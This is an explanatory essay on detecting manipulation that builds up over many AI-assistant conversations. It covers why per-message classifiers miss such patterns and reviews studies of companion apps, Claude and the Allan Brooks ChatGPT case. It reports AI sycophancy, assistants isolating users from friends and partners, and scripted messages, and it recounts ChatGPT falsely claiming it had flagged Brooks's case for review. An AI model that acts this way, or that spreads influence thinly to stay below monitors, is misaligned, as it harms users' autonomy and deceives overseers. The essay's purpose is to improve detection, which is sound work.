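# Detecting manipulation that builds up over long and repeated conversations with AI assistants

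## What cumulative manipulation is and how messages are usually checked

Cumulative manipulation is influence by an AI assistant that bypasses a person's own judgement and becomes visible only across many messages. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that most safety evaluations of the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude judge a single message. A single message may contain too little to show this kind of influence.

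In an invented example, a woman wants to leave her job and open a bakery with her savings. Her sister, who keeps the books for several small shops, has told her to sell at weekend markets for a year first. In the first week, the assistant replies that the sister's caution comes from love and that the choice is the woman's own. Ten days later, it remarks that families often still see us as we were at twenty. After a tense phone call between the sisters, it tells her she can take a break from discussing the bakery with her sister. In week five, it builds her a budget and adds that she can test ideas with it without defending them. In week seven, she asks whether to show her sister the lease, and it suggests she work out what she thinks first. In the sixth reply, two months after the first, it helps her write a resignation letter and mentions in passing her sister's habit of discouraging her.

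A decent friend might write any one of these. Together they have turned the sister from an adviser into an obstacle, and nobody has dealt with what she actually said about the markets. (The sister may of course be wrong, or a bully. The six replies do not settle that, but a reviewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to ask.)

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, traces such risk to the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of exchanges between users and AI. Ordering matters a good deal in the bakery case, because the advice to get clear in her own mind first is harmless unless the earlier remarks came before it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a taxonomy of the effects of long chatbot use, includes "distributed persuasion", which is pressure spread so thinly across sessions that a detector examining a single session misses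 it. The two papers establish that the pattern is conceivable, but not how often it happens, which depends first on what counts as manipulation.

### Four criteria for manipulation

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, even between humans. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer four criteria for defining it: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition can require all four, or only some of them if it is meant to be looser.

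A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues define this precisely with causal influence diagrams, graphs that link a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from a decision through the user's beliefs to that quantity, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Assistants trained on human approval plausibly have such a path, since a reply that wins over the rater scores well. But a model can also learn manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and internet posts, and someone examining only the training objective would not discover this. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied these diagrams to language models.

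Intent, in their sense, requires that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about whether there is a mind behind the plan. In formal tests of intent, an investigator checks whether the system had alternatives, foresaw the result and stood to benefit from it. This requires knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which a language model holds only implicitly, if at all. A newer approach is to have the model write down its thoughts. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models in simulated dialogues where the assistant writes a private thought before each reply, and judges read both. The thoughts give the judges more evidence, but they are also model output and may omit whatever drove the reply.

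Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but people misjudge this, and being asked encourages them to say they noticed something. The woman with the bakery plan has read every word the assistant wrote, but she may not have noticed which way the messages push her overall.

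Showing harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the assistant, because people also change their minds over two months on their own. Someone must also decide which changes are bad, such as whether quitting the job is a harm if the bakery does well. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, make this easier by separating two kinds of harm. Process harm is getting around a person's capacity to reason, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or actions change to their own detriment. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, this Google DeepMind team found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. Text that looks manipulative is therefore weak evidence that anyone was influenced. The experiments used short chats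 in which the researchers had given the model a covert goal, so they provide little evidence about months of use.

All four criteria are therefore hard to establish for a language model, and intent is the hardest to establish from a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues still describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. But they measure it by counting cues and tracking changes in belief and behaviour, which doesn't require knowing whether anything was deliberate. For detection, it makes more sense to drop the intent requirement, because a woman who has stopped consulting her sister is in the same position whether or not the assistant intended it.

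European law takes a partly similar approach. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that manipulate without any human intending them to, for instance because the training data contained many manipulative techniques. The harms described in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, include those "accumulated over time". But the ban applies only where significant harm has resulted or is reasonably likely, and the guidelines exempt merely incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

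Carroll and colleagues raise a good objection to leaving intent out of the definition. They warn that it becomes too broad, because it would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out behaviours. They call this an accident because the system does not do it consistently. The objection applies less to cumulative manipulation, which by definition takes many turns. It still applies somewhat, since a long run of replies can lean one way because the user leaned that way first.

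Rational persuasion, habit and attachment are ordinary, but they can look like manipulation in a transcript. In rational persuasion, the assistant offers honest reasons that the person can inspect and reject. A habit is repeated use that leaves judgement intact, such as opening the assistant every morning to plan meals. Attachment is affection for the assistant, which, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, can be meaningful without undermining well-being or autonomy. The borders are not sharp. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking, which persuade without giving new information but do not seem clearly manipulative.

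### How a per-message classifier works

A per-message classifier is a model that gives each message its own score or label. An application sends text to the classifier, which returns a score for each category of harm it covers. The application flags message *t* if its score *s*ₜ meets or exceeds a threshold *τ* (*s*ₜ ≥ *τ*). It may then, for example, hide the message or send it to a human reviewer. This rule doesn't take the scores of earlier messages into account.

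OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind. Its scores, from 0 to 1, are the model's confidence that the text belongs to a category. A score of 0.2 for violence means the text probably contains no violence, not that it contains mild violence. High scores also need interpretation, since a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, and a refusal can trigger a flag merely because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block.

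The classifier has thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and several kinds of sexual and violent content, but none for manipulation or reliance. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a classifier that developers can download and run themselves. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the violated categories from a default list of fourteen, which also omits manipulation and reliance. The six bakery replies would probably pass both systems.

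Developers can fairly easily add a missing category, such as "manipulation", by writing it into Llama Guard's prompt. The new category would probably not catch the bakery case, since the model would still be classifying whether the latest reply is itself manipulative.

### What a classifier reads and what it labels

A classifier can read a whole conversation and still judge only one message. Llama Guard 4's prompt includes the conversation but calls for an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the assistant. Earlier messages help resolve ambiguity, since "yes, do it tonight" means something different after a question about laundry than after a question about an overdose. Under this instruction, a classifier that had read all six bakery replies could correctly label the sixth, which is mostly a resignation letter, as fine.

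Researchers who study emotional use of chatbots have built their tools in a similar way. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote classifiers for cues such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. The example prompt includes earlier messages only as context for the last one. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied donated chats with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, gave their detectors up to five turns before the target turn and up to five after it. Because it uses later turns, this set-up suits stored transcripts better than live warnings.

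Other studies label longer stretches of conversation. Yue and colleagues have a judge rate each four-turn dialogue from 0 to 10 on fifteen manipulation strategies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated each of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

| Source | What the model reads | What receives the label |
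|---|---|---|
| Meta | The conversation up to the latest message | The latest message |
| Phang and colleagues, message classifiers | A message and earlier ones | That message |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A turn with up to five turns on either side | That turn |
| Yue and colleagues | A four-turn dialogue | The dialogue |
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation | The conversation |

### Three units and three patterns

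A turn is one message by the user or the assistant. A conversation is one thread of messages that share a context, and it may continue over several days. A session is one continuous period of use, within a single conversation or across several. Detection can work at the level of the message, the conversation or the user (all of one person's conversations taken together).

The same labels give different results when counted by turn than when counted by transcript. Human annotators working with Nguyen and colleagues marked behaviours related to emotional overreliance, which is reliance on an AI for support that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They found such behaviours in 9.8% of users' turns but in 63.2% of the 114 transcripts. Neither figure measures manipulation, because the labels describe what users did. The most common label was for sharing details of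 private life.

Phang and colleagues used all three units. In a 28-day trial, they labelled messages and counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was. For ChatGPT's general traffic, they asked about each whole conversation in a single query. They then scored each user by the share of that user's conversations that a classifier flagged. This share ignores the order of the conversations, so a user whose dependence is growing can get the same score as one whose dependence is fading.

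Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts and could not follow a user across conversations, although they argue that instances which seem innocuous alone compound when repeated. If the woman had started a new conversation each time, their method would have treated her six conversations about a bakery as unrelated. The assistant itself might have been able to connect them if it had a memory of her earlier chats.

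Three patterns are worth looking for in the larger units. The first is isolation from other advisers, where replies lower the user's opinion of people they would otherwise consult, or give the user reasons to consult them less. Nguyen and colleagues describe how this works in companion apps, where one supportive reply may be appropriate but repeated replies that encourage withdrawal from other people may strengthen overreliance.

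Reliance grows when a user brings more decisions or more distress to the assistant and finds it harder to manage without it. Frequent use alone proves little. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference or lost skills disempowering in themselves, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They ask whether the person still sees the situation accurately and acts on their own values.

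A shift of framing changes the question the user is trying to answer. The woman began by asking whether a year of markets was worth the wait and ended up asking why her sister discourages her, though the assistant never argued that the second question was better. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can contribute to such a shift because each reply accepts a little more of the user's account. In the 13,000 simulated dialogues that Yue and colleagues scored, flat denial of facts never appeared, while a strategy they call perspectival subversion averaged between 2 and 3 points out of 10. Hidden instructions set the assistant's goal and another language model played the user, so the scores do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that a check for false statements would miss much of what the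 judge marked as manipulation.

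## Why a message-by-message check can miss the pattern

Each of an assistant's messages can pass a correct check even though together they amount to cumulative manipulation, as with the six bakery replies. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, attributes multi-turn harms to gradual exposure. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, cites accounts from families of harmed users. The families describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. But they don't know how a classifier would have scored the messages, and "gradual" can mean several things.

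A developer who suspects that a per-message classifier is missing manipulation can give it more of the earlier messages, lower its threshold for flagging, or have it score units longer than a single message. Which of these helps depends on why the classifier misses the pattern.

### Steps that stay below the threshold

Suppose a doctoral student tells an assistant that her supervisor wants a chapter rewritten. The assistant replies, "Supervisors can forget how much work a draft takes." Three days later it says, "You probably know this material better than he does by now." The week after that, it says, "You could finish the whole thing before showing him any more." A classifier that detects when an assistant discourages outside advice might score these replies 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45. If the application only flags replies that score at least 0.7, it will flag none of them.

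If these are confidence scores, like OpenAI's, each reply probably isn't discouragement. The last suggestion might even be good advice for a student who stops every few pages to ask for approval.

More context would help a little, since a classifier that had read the first two remarks might score the third one higher. A lower threshold would catch all three, but it would also flag more harmless messages. Scoring a larger unit than a single message would work better, because three weak signals about the same supervisor are stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on the formula that combines them and on whether the classifier is making the same mistake three times.

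Current tools may not provide even weak signals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a chatbot given a harmful hidden goal and an interface that told users which manipulative tactics it was using, based on the chatbot's own plan. When the researchers tried an independent classifier instead, it scored below 0.11 on kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining results that unreliable would mostly add up noise.

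### Harmless remarks that recur for weeks

A widower might tell an AI assistant one evening that the house is very quiet, and it might reply, "I'm here whenever you want to talk." He might write something similar on each of the next forty evenings and get nearly the same reply. A message-by-message check would be right to score that reply close to zero for manipulation every time. But the assistant may still have gone wrong by never asking, in those forty evenings, whether there is anyone he could ring.

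Lowering the classifier's threshold won't catch this pattern unless the threshold falls to zero. Giving the classifier more context won't help either if the user opens a new conversation each evening, because it then has no earlier messages to read. Counting over several weeks would help, but someone has to decide to count something as innocuous as offers of company, which there is no reason to include in a list of harm categories.

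In a Psychiatric Times interview (2026) on testing chatbots with simulated patients, Monperrus and Stenqvist contrast replies that leave a user room to check a belief against reality with replies that take that room away. They argue that dozens of the second kind can deepen isolation and entrench distorted thinking, and that testers can measure how often a chatbot produces them.

Sharma and colleagues found something comparable in real conversations with Claude. Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a conversation, choosing the emojis and giving instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Helping a nervous person word one text is ordinary assistance, but after a hundred it is fair to ask how much of the courtship is still the person's own. Because the exchanges were in one conversation, a judge who read the whole of it could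 notice the repetition.

Counting by conversation can hide how often a behavior occurs, even when every label is right. Phang and colleagues used a rule in their trial that would count forty offers of company in one conversation the same as a single offer. A companion paper by Fang and colleagues avoids this by counting messages.

One behaviour Nguyen and colleagues looked for, compulsive return, is largely a matter of frequency. Their annotators found a single instance in 12,726 user turns, and none of the language models they tested as detectors caught it. The models also missed all five turns in which users indicated no need to talk to other people. So few examples are weak evidence of how hard these behaviours are to detect. Still, people who return compulsively may not mention it, and a record of when they used the app might show it more directly than their messages.

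### Changes between one message and another

Some patterns appear only when two messages are compared. Say a man asks for help with his debts, and the assistant answers, "You could call a debt charity, ask your bank for a payment plan, or work out a budget with me." Two months later he has missed another payment, and it replies, "Let's go through the budget again." That reply is fine on its own, but it leaves out the charity and the bank, and a classifier given only that reply can't detect the omission. Advice can also reverse. The assistant might tell him in April to leave his pension alone, then call cashing it in sensible in June, when nothing has changed except that he now wants to.

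Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the later reply contains not even a faint sign of trouble. More context does help if it reaches back far enough and the judge is told to compare replies, but it often doesn't reach far. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the transcripts of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and gave their scoring model the three messages before the one it was to label. Three messages would not reach from June back to April. Scoring pairs of replies to the same question, or the whole conversation, makes comparison the task. The judge must also check why the advice changed, because dropping the payment plan is reasonable if the bank has refused one.

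Giving a judge the earlier conversation has a drawback too, because it may bias the rating of the current reply. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes using GPT-5-mini to rate each reply on a three-point scale in simulated conversations based on real cases of harm. The researchers gave the model a description of the user's situation but withheld the conversation to avoid this bias. That is sensible for finding which reply went wrong, but it can't detect a reply that reverses an earlier one. A provider that wants to detect both needs two judgements, one made with the earlier conversation and one without it.

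The same difficulty arises with what users write. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) argues that safety tests should reflect how people reveal distress, often gradually and during conversations about work or study. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a message can look harmless while a pattern in a long conversation, or across several, is worrying. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT has become better at recognising such signals. These are signs that a user may come to harm or cause it, rather than signs of influence by the assistant, but a reviewer of single messages would miss that influence for the same reason.

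### A starting point that moves

In January, a user writes that his manager seems distracted, and the assistant replies, "That must be unsettling." In February he writes that she is avoiding him, and it replies, "That's a hard pattern to ignore." In March he writes that she wants him gone, and it replies, "Then let's start documenting everything." Each time, the assistant accepts what he has just said or goes slightly further, and he builds on that reply in his next message.

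A check on each message can miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose a user's confidence that his manager is against him rises from 10% to 70% in twelve steps of five percentage points. A check that flags only replies that move his confidence by ten points or more would miss every step. Lowering the threshold to five points would catch them all, but it would also flag much of the sympathy that assistants offer people who have had a bad day at work.

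Adding recent messages as context can make the manipulation harder to detect. The window moves forward with the conversation, so by March every message in it was written on the assumption that the manager is hostile. This makes the offer to document everything look more reasonable than it would on its own. The classifier needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the user's first description of the manager, and should score how much a late stretch of the conversation differs from an early one.

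Asking him whether he has been influenced may not settle the question. *Affective AI Safety* argues that the timescale of a harm affects whether a person can perceive it at all, and that long-term harms can shift the expectations and emotional judgement the person would use to notice them. *Long-term Measurements* describes very small shifts in political and moral views that compound over many sessions. Neither work measures how often this happens. The manager may also actually want him gone, and the transcript would look much the same if so. A large distance is therefore only a reason to read the conversation.

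### What a lower threshold would cost

A lower threshold would catch the remarks about the student's supervisor, but also a great many kind and harmless replies. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. These people came for warm replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion app Replika, notes that validation may be supportive in a benign situation and harmful in a high-risk one. A classifier that scores each sentence alone must flag "Your feelings make sense" in both situations or in neither.

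Rarity makes this worse than it looks in testing. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets with one positive turn for every four negative ones, and they warn that the resulting precision (the share of flags that are right) would not hold at natural rates. Their transcripts show how large the gap could be. In 16 of the 12,726 user turns, annotators found an exclusivity claim, which treats the AI as uniquely able to meet the user's needs. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of such claims and wrongly flags 2% of all other turns:

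- In a test set with the 16 claims and 64 other turns, it makes about 14 correct flags and 1 wrong one.
- In the full set of 12,726 turns, it makes about 14 correct flags and 254 wrong ones.
- If a lower threshold lets it catch all 16 claims but raises the rate of wrong flags to 10%, it makes 16 correct flags and 1,271 wrong ones.

So reviewers would read about a thousand more wrongly flagged turns to find one or two more real claims. In general, if a share *p* of messages has the feature, and a detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, its precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, wrong flags far outnumber right ones unless *f* is tiny too. These were users' turns, but the arithmetic is the same for an assistant's replies.

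Because of this trade-off, Moore and colleagues set a higher threshold for descriptions concerning self-harm or violence. Their model rated how well each message matched a description from 0 to 10, and they required a 9 for these descriptions and a 7 for most others. Two of the researchers then read all 133 user messages that the model had marked as violent thoughts, and rejected 51 of them. The model seems unlikely to do better on a description like "subtly discourages outside advice" with a lower threshold.

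Thresholds can work differently when a judge reads more than one message. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written criteria. The judge evaluated each dialogue in context five times for signs of a parasocial bond, a one-sided emotional attachment, and the study compared three levels of strictness for combining the five verdicts. Some dialogues were flattering but showed no such bond, which helps show whether a judge confuses the two. The study used only 30 dialogues, all generated by Claude, so the results cannot show how many ordinary users a deployed system would flag.

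In that study, the judge sometimes detected the bond from the user's first message, so message-by-message checks don't always miss the pattern. The best-documented case of a harmful long exchange seems at first to contradict the claim that they miss it.

### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs. The exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks was caught up in it for about three weeks before he broke free, with some help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

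Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He tested a sample of 200 messages with classifiers that OpenAI had published from its joint research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

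These strong signals come from labels on single messages, and detecting them required neither a lower threshold nor a month of context. Harm of this kind is therefore sometimes visible in an individual message.

The labels record agreement and flattery, which are not the same as delusion, let alone manipulation. A single message telling a user he has an unusual mind is no cause for alarm, since teachers say such things to pupils every day. Brooks's conversation was alarming because nine messages in ten did this. A check that looks at each message separately and keeps no tally does not calculate that proportion.

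It's also unclear how unusual the proportion was. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy by one of the paper's figures, and more than 80% by another. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion. High rates are evidently not unique to Brooks, but all 19 people in that study had reported harm, and Adler's sample came from one man. Neither source gives the rate for people who chat at length without being harmed. Moore and colleagues say that the behaviours they labelled also occur in ordinary conversations. They recommend using their tool to produce broad statistics or choose what humans should read, not to decide which conversations are delusional. A provider would need to compare ordinary conversations before it could say that 85% is too high.

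Nobody is known to have acted on the scores at the time. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using these classifiers. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun to encourage breaks in long sessions. In the reply Nolan quotes, OpenAI does not say whether anyone now tallies the scores.

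Brooks himself then supplied a much clearer signal than any classifier could. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it, and it falsely assured him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither trigger such a review nor find out whether an automatic system has raised a flag. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, and then with a general message about errors in its output. Given how they handled a plain written complaint from the user, a classifier score of 0.9 in a database would probably not have received more attention.

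### Invisible signals and uncounted signals

A message-by-message check can miss the pattern for two reasons. The signal may not appear in any single message. Or it may appear in individual messages, and a classifier may even be able to label it, but nobody adds up the labels or has the job of responding to the total.

The cases of the man with debts and the man with the distant manager both involve invisible signals. Adding up the scores would not reveal the pattern in either case, because each message correctly scores zero. The judge has to answer a different question, such as which options have disappeared since April or how far the user's view has moved from where it began. That requires looking at more than one message at a time and, in the manager's case, comparing against a fixed starting point.

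Nobody counted the signals in Brooks's conversations. The classifiers labelled most of the messages, so giving them better context would have changed little. OpenAI would have needed to run them on live conversations, keep the results, decide what proportion of labelled messages was abnormal, and give someone the authority to step in. This work is mostly administrative and could begin with existing classifiers, whereas nobody has yet shown that a model can reliably notice when a reply fails to mention a debt charity.

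The cases of the student and the widower fall in between. The student's three scores are weak, so adding them up would help only if the classifier were better than the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The widower's forty evenings would be easy to count once someone had decided to label offers of company.

A provider can find out which failure it has by running its message classifiers, as Adler did, over transcripts of cases it knows ended badly. If the scores are high compared with those for ordinary conversations of similar length, the problem is in how the provider adds them up. Low scores suggest that the judge needs a different question or that the classifier is poor, and people would have to read the transcripts to tell which.

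## Isolation from other advisers and growing reliance

Isolation and reliance on an assistant can each cause the other. Someone with fewer people to ask has more reason to ask an assistant, and once they have its answer, they have less reason to call a friend.

A nurse who quarrels with her ward manager during a run of night shifts might tell an assistant about it at four in the morning, when her friends are asleep. The assistant asks sensible questions and she feels calmer. The next night she returns with more of the story. By the time her oldest friend rings on Sunday, she has talked the whole thing through and says only that work is fine.

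After a month of this, the friend knows much less about the quarrel than the assistant does, provided the nurse has kept to one conversation or the assistant has a memory. When the nurse asks the friend whether to request a transfer, the answer is vague, and the nurse sensibly gives it less weight. Next time she asks only the assistant. None of the assistant's replies disparaged the friend, but the nurse kept returning because it supported her when she confided in it. She then confided in fewer people, which led her to defer to the assistant.

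*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a similar loop in companion apps, drawing on earlier research. People often turned to these apps because they were lonely, and continued use could cut them off further from the people around them.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the order of the steps. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had made chatbots a bigger part of daily life at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Those who had come mainly for companionship later used them more intensively. Disclosure predicted only further disclosure, so people who confided a lot at the start were no more likely to become heavier users.

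If that result holds, confiding is more a result of heavy use than a cause of it, and the first step in the nurse's story matters less than the return visits. The loop also breaks quite often, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. But two surveys a year apart show little of what happened in between, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second one, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

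### Signs in the messages

Some signs of isolation or reliance appear in the user's messages and others in the assistant's. A reviewer can recognise a few from one message, but for most they have to count occurrences or compare the message with earlier ones.

| Sign | Whose messages | Can one message show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the AI understands the user as no person does | User's or assistant's | Yes |
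| Disparaging a friend, relative or professional | User's or assistant's | Yes if it is open, rarely if it consists of mild remarks |
| Pleading with a user who wants to leave | Assistant's | Yes, with the user's goodbye as context |
| Asking permission for everyday decisions | User's | It can show one request, but not the habit |
| Using the assistant's scripts word for word | Both | It can show the script, but not whether the user sent it |
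| Returning after trying to stop | User's | Only if the user mentions it |
| Consulting other people less | User's | Only if the user mentions it |
| Handing over bigger decisions than before | User's | No |

A single warning sign is easier to judge when it comes from the assistant than when it comes from the user. An assistant that writes "nobody else understands you" has done something wrong even if it never does so again, but it is ordinary for a user to ask once whether to text somebody back. A user's criticism of other advisers is harder to interpret. A man who calls his therapist useless may be right, and the reviewer has only his account to go on.

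### Overreliance and harm in companion chats

Nguyen and colleagues built their taxonomy in two parts so they could ask how often reliance and harm occur together. The first part lists 14 behaviours, drawn from 44 research papers, that show how a user relies on an AI. The second part lists 35 harms, drawn from another 69 papers on relationships between people and with AI. These include harms to the individual, such as lost confidence, to one relationship, or to the person's wider social life.

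A harm counts only if the annotators can connect it to the AI. A user's heartbreak over his wife's affair does not count if he had it when he arrived, because the chatbot did not cause it. But if he then becomes angry because the chatbot responds to his news by asking his name, as happened to one Replika user in the study, his anger counts.

The researchers used chats that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier project. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators labelled each conversation, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority agreed on. The table lists the five most common behaviours and three rare ones related to isolation or compulsion.

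| Behaviour | Labelled user turns | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 |
| Deferring to it on emotional matters | 87 | 13 |
| Claiming that it meets needs nobody else can | 16 | 5 |
| Indicating no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
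| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

Annotators labelled at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of user turns, partly because a single labelled turn is enough to count a whole conversation. The median conversation with any of these behaviours had four labelled turns. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all labelled turns, so an average over the 110 users describes almost none of them well.

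Annotators found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). They labeled negative emotions most often, followed by dependency, and never used the labels for isolation or social exclusion. This is only weak evidence that isolation is rare, because chat logs seldom show when a user misses time with other people.

The two parts of the taxonomy also overlap. "Emotional dependence" in the list of behaviours and "dependency" in the list of harms both describe relying on the AI for support, although the harm label is meant to cover only reliance that is excessive or reduces the person's autonomy. The two labels occurred together 11 times. Some of the apparent link between overreliance and harm comes from these overlapping definitions.

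The individual cases don't much resemble a chatbot drawing people away from their friends. One woman's chatbot encouraged her to seek human support, including from a therapist, and she replied she could not afford one. She had good friends but did not see how talking to them about her problems would help. Another woman, afraid of losing her boyfriend, wrote that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. She also told the chatbot she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. Her deference is clear from that one message, but we can't tell from it whether the chatbot had anything to do with her having nobody else.

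To detect these behaviours automatically, Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma, Kimi and GLM, which they could run themselves without sending intimate chats to another company. They built a separate detector for each behaviour. Some prompts included worked examples, some let the model reason before answering, and in some tests the three models voted.

A detector passed if its F1 score for the behaviour reached 0.70 and its average F1 for presence and absence reached 0.80. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. At least one detector configuration passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best detector for claims of exclusivity scored 0.957, and the best for emotional deference scored 0.931. The best detector for treating the AI as a genuine companion only just passed,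 at 0.700, probably because affection towards a chatbot looks much like ordinary politeness.

These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of many configurations for each behaviour using the same messages on which they reported its score. One detector's perfect score is based on only seven positive turns from four conversations. The models all missed the same two behaviours, one of which, indicating no need to talk to other people, is the most direct sign of isolation on the list.

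The study also offers little evidence on how reliance grows. Only 63 of the donors' exports contained usable timestamps, and the median history among those covered about a tenth of a day. Most of these records are too short to show a trend, although a few people had talked to their companions for months.

### Authority and scripts in conversations with Claude

People use general-purpose assistants for a different mix of purposes. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level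 scale that still allows quite a few disagreements.

Severe ratings were rare for all three risks, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common severe rating was for the risk of false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. But the average depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and under 1% of those were rated moderate or higher for any of the risks. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%.

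These ratings measure potential influence, which a doctor also has over a patient and usually uses well. The researchers counted actual distortion only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Both are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following advice may not go back and tell the assistant.

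Sharma and colleagues also rated "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a superior. In one group of conversations, it continued for between 6 and over 100 exchanges. Users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked "may I" before basic decisions. More often they treated it as an expert or mentor, which is a fairly normal way to treat a knowledgeable source. In some of the flagged conversations, the user instead demanded that Claude call them "Master", so the classifier was partly detecting any talk of hierarchy.

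In the scripting cases, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and also drafted job applications, legal documents and messages to relatives. Users often accepted the text unchanged and returned for the next instruction. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many later regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me".

The clearest way Claude could isolate users in this study was by judging other people in their lives. In one group of conversations, lasting from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them. Users accepted these descriptions and in some cases ended relationships because of them. Claude had only the user's account, whereas a friend has often met the partner. Still, some of the partners may well have been abusive, and a good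 friend might have given the same advice.

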